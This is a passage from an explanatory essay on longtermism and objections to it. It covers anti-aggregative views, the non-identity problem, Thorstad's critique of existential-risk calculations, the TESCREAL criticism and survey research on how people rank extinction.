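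Even if we fail to prevent a dictatorship, it may be hard to find anyone whom we have made worse off. Large changes to society affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living under the dictator would probably not have been born if we had prevented the dictatorship. If their lives were worth living, they could not complain that we should have done something else, because then they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen considers whether it stops us from inferring what we ought to do from what would be best for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill answer with the example of climate change. Most of its victims are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change which people are born. If that removed our reasons to protect them, governments would have little duty to act, which Greaves and MacAskill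 think is clearly false.

### Where the strongest claims are

A numbers skeptic looks for the person with the strongest claim, and that person may well live in the future. Moreno points out that if nearly everyone who will ever live is yet to be born, then the person with the worst life and the person we could help most probably are too. The size of the future population therefore matters even on a view like Taurek's, because a larger population is more likely to include someone in an extremely bad situation. At this stage of the argument, someone who refuses to add up claims seems to have as much reason as Greaves and MacAskill to focus on the far future.

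An agreement made in advance, like the one between Taurek's ship owners, does not lead to a policy of helping the greatest number across all of history, because we already know that we live now and that such a policy would put us last. To include future people in the agreement, we would have to imagine that each of them had roughly the same chance of being born at any time. Moreno doubts that this makes sense.

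The view gives little priority to the far future because we are unlikely to succeed in helping people who live then. Moreno, like Curran, discounts claims for improbability, so even the worst-off person who will ever live has only a weak claim if we have almost no chance of helping that person.

A huge population could still matter to a skeptic about adding up claims if each member had an independent chance of benefiting. In one of Moreno's examples, you can either relieve one person's medium pain for certain or give each of 100,000 people a 1 in 100 chance of relief from intense pain. Somebody in the large group will almost certainly gain more than the one person would have, so a skeptic who judges ex post has a reason to help the group. But reducing extinction risk or preventing an AI takeover, like Arthur's research, helps either everybody or nobody. Moreno therefore tentatively concludes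 that refusing to add up claims does not support a focus on the far future.

The skeptic's view does not necessarily support a focus on the present either. Many more people will live over the next few centuries than are alive today, and we may still have a fair chance of helping them. Moreno thinks a skeptic should perhaps look for the strongest claims in this nearer future. A skeptic could also support work to prevent extinction if it was likely enough to succeed. But the conclusion depends on guesses about the worst lives to come and our chance of improving them, and Moreno admits that finding the strongest claim in all of time may be at least as hard as predicting which action would do the most good.

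### Helping future people with confidence

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran reaches a similar result without relying on doubts about people who never exist. Curran assumes that the number of future people is fixed and that they can complain about their well-being just as we can. Even so, their complaints about our failure to help are weak, for the same reason the citizens' claims were weak when Arthur chose between AI research and ten patients.

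The same reasoning seemed to rule out flood walls, and Curran offers contractualists two replies to that problem. One is to judge a whole program of protection instead of each project, since a large enough program will almost certainly save somebody. In principle, many separate attempts to prevent global catastrophes could also be almost certain to save somebody. But Curran thinks each attempt improves the odds so little that nobody could make enough of them to be nearly certain of success.

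Curran acknowledges that this reply has an awkward consequence. A justified program remains justified when officials add a worthless project to it, as long as the project does not take help from anyone with an equally strong claim.

Curran's other reply is that a low chance of saving lives can have different causes. An evacuation plan for a city beneath a volcano may be very likely to work if the volcano erupts, and the chance of an eruption grows over the centuries. The longer the plan stays in use, the more confident we can be that it will save somebody. Efforts to help people in the far future have a low chance of success because we cannot reliably control what happens, and a longer period does not make us more confident. Contractualists who judge ex post can therefore support protecting some people who are not yet born, for example by designing safer houses today for the future residents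 of an earthquake zone.

Contractualists who judge ex ante would have to look for benefits that are almost certain to arrive. Curran suggests leaving money in trust, or funding research, health and literacy so that people become better off sooner. But bringing progress forward by five years might benefit each future person only slightly. Although the total benefit could be enormous, each person's claim would be weak compared with that of a patient who is about to die.

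### Very high stakes

Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if we don't always have to do the most good, as many people believe, this matters less when the stakes are very high. For example, you normally shouldn't lie, but most people think you should lie to save a friend's life. In wartime, people may have to give up comforts and take risks that nobody could demand of them in peacetime. They conclude that if an enormous amount of good is at stake, and the best options require only modest sacrifices and no serious wrongdoing, we ought to choose one of those options. They think decisions about the far future often meet these conditions.

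Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, replies that it matters how the stakes are divided among people. When you lie to save a life, the person you save has far more to lose than the person you deceive, and you can see this without adding up harms across people. Heikkinen contrasts this with a choice between saving one person's life and preventing every broken fingernail in the history of the universe. The total harm from broken nails might be enormous, but someone who objects to adding up small harms will still save the life. They may even agree that preventing the broken nails would have the better outcome, but deny that we ought to do it.

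In another of Heikkinen's examples, Lisa must spend $1 million on medical treatment. She can save one person from dying now, or set up a foundation that will treat a million people's minor ailments over hundreds of years. Heikkinen thinks preserving humanity may resemble setting up the foundation. Even if coming into existence benefits a person, it may benefit them less than escaping extreme poverty benefits someone alive today. If so, reducing extinction risk would favor a great many moderate benefits over fewer large ones.

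Greaves and MacAskill had tried to block this sort of reply with cases in which we have duties even though we do very little for any one person, such as voting, joining an important protest, cutting one's carbon emissions, and fighting for Britain in the Second World War. Heikkinen answers that small benefits can matter when nothing more important competes with them. You may have a duty to vote, but not if it meant leaving someone to die on the way to the polling station. Greaves and MacAskill note, in a footnote prompted by a referee, that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

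This works well for voting, but less well for the war. A soldier may lose his life, while his service only slightly improves any other person's prospects. If we compare claims in pairs, his claim to stay at home is stronger than anybody's claim that he should go. Yet if every soldier stayed at home, the country could lose the war and millions might suffer terribly. Heikkinen points out that a citizen might have a duty to take part that does not depend on the size of the benefits. That may explain the soldier's duty, but it needs a separate argument.

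The forum post *in defense of stakes sensitivity* defends Greaves and MacAskill by arguing that caring about high stakes is compatible with caring about each individual, including future individuals. It adds that a good person wants to act well, not just to fulfill duties. A skeptic like Doggett could accept that point and help the larger number, but it would not persuade Taurek.

Heikkinen thinks longtermists could try to accommodate people who reject aggregation by concentrating on futures of extreme suffering, where each person would have a great deal to lose. But the chance of preventing such a future may also be tiny. Heikkinen therefore advises longtermists to argue that claims do add up, instead of hoping their conclusion will suit everybody.

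### How long the future is likely to last

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) disputes the size of the totals. He grants that the value of lives can be added together and that creating happy people is good, so his criticism does not rely on numbers skepticism.

Bostrom's calculation treats a small cut in the risk of extinction as a small chance of securing all 10¹⁶ lives. But humanity has to survive every century, not just this one. A billion years is ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving them all is

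(1 − *r*)^10,000,000

To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, we would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. Thorstad concludes that a cut in risk that looks tiny over the whole billion years may require making each century about 100,000 times safer, and that people alive today have little control over risks in the distant future.

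In a simple version of his model, ten billion people live in each century, and we can lower only this century's risk, by 1 in 100 million. If the risk in every later century is *r*, surviving this century gives an average of 1/*r* centuries of human life, counting this one.

| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if we survive this one | Lives gained from the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 500 |
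| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 million |

The bottom row matches Greaves and MacAskill's calculation with 10¹⁴ future people. The top row uses a risk level that people worried about extinction often give for this century. The same cut prevents about 83 expected deaths among people now alive, so if the risk stays at 20%, counting future generations makes the case for safety several times stronger, not thousands of times.

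The more dangerous we think the coming centuries are, the less we gain by surviving this one. Thorstad applies this to an estimate that protection against biological disasters would cost $18 to $50 per year of life added. If humanity faces a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. The best global health charities can add a year of life for about $100.

Longtermists can answer that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, perhaps because we learn to manage dangerous technology. If so, surviving this century would be worth much more than the value in the top row. Even a 1% chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% per century is enough by itself to make the cut worth 10,000 lives. Thorstad's argument is therefore weaker against people who can give a good reason to expect a long period of safety than against those who treat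 the vast totals as obvious.

Greaves and Tarsney think the usual arguments support only a minimal form of longtermism. Their paper *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* leaves open whether the far future should guide much larger investments. Greaves and MacAskill are also unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

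### Critics in AI ethics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres criticize longtermism as one of several related movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that have encouraged companies to try to build artificial general intelligence. They trace some of the ideas behind these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argue that the promise of a distant utopia, or the threat of extinction, draws attention away from people whom AI companies already exploit or harm. They think engineers should build systems with limited and well-defined purposes instead of artificial general intelligence.

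That argument does not require numbers skepticism. Many of the present harms that concern Gebru and Torres affect large numbers of people, so counting people would give those harms more weight. Their claims about the history and influence of longtermism also do not settle whether its premises are true. A bad history may be a reason to examine an idea more carefully, but it does not change how much 10¹⁴ future people would matter.

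Elsewhere, Torres comes closer to the philosophical dispute by complaining that longtermists treat people as containers for value. This resembles the worry that adding up lives makes people replaceable. Chappell answers that you can care about each person separately and still want more of them to live. That answer also applies to future people who are going to exist. It is harder to apply to someone who will exist only if we decide to bring about a larger future, because there is not yet anyone in particular to care about.

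Other critics question whether the enormous future is possible or worth what it would require. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* calls the vision of 10⁴⁵ happy digital people fanciful. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects to MacAskill's view that a good future requires continued economic growth and technological progress, even at great sacrifice. Someone could accept both objections and still count every life.

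### How people rank the three outcomes

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's comparison in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They surveyed about 2,500 people from the British and American public and from among British students. In their version, participants ranked three outcomes (no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone) and then said which difference was greater. Only about 23% of those who saw the basic version agreed with Parfit that the greater difference was between the two catastrophes.

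The proportion who thought extinction was uniquely bad rose to about 44% when the catastrophes threatened zebras instead of humans, and to about 47% when the catastrophes sterilized people instead of killing them. It also rose when the researchers asked participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a large majority agreed with Parfit when told that the survivors would go on to create a much better world.

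These results suggest that many people think first about the victims of a catastrophe and less about the generations that would follow. They are not evidence that people ignore numbers, because anyone who simply counted deaths would give the majority's answer. A catastrophe that kills 80% of today's population would cause about 6.6 billion deaths, and killing the rest would add about 1.7 billion.

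A later set of studies, *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* by Matthew Coleman and colleagues, asked people in the United States and China how much priority society should give to preventing extinction. Most wanted society to do much more than it does now. The typical American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be about 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. Greaves and MacAskill reckon that a 0.1% risk is enough to make it the highest priority.
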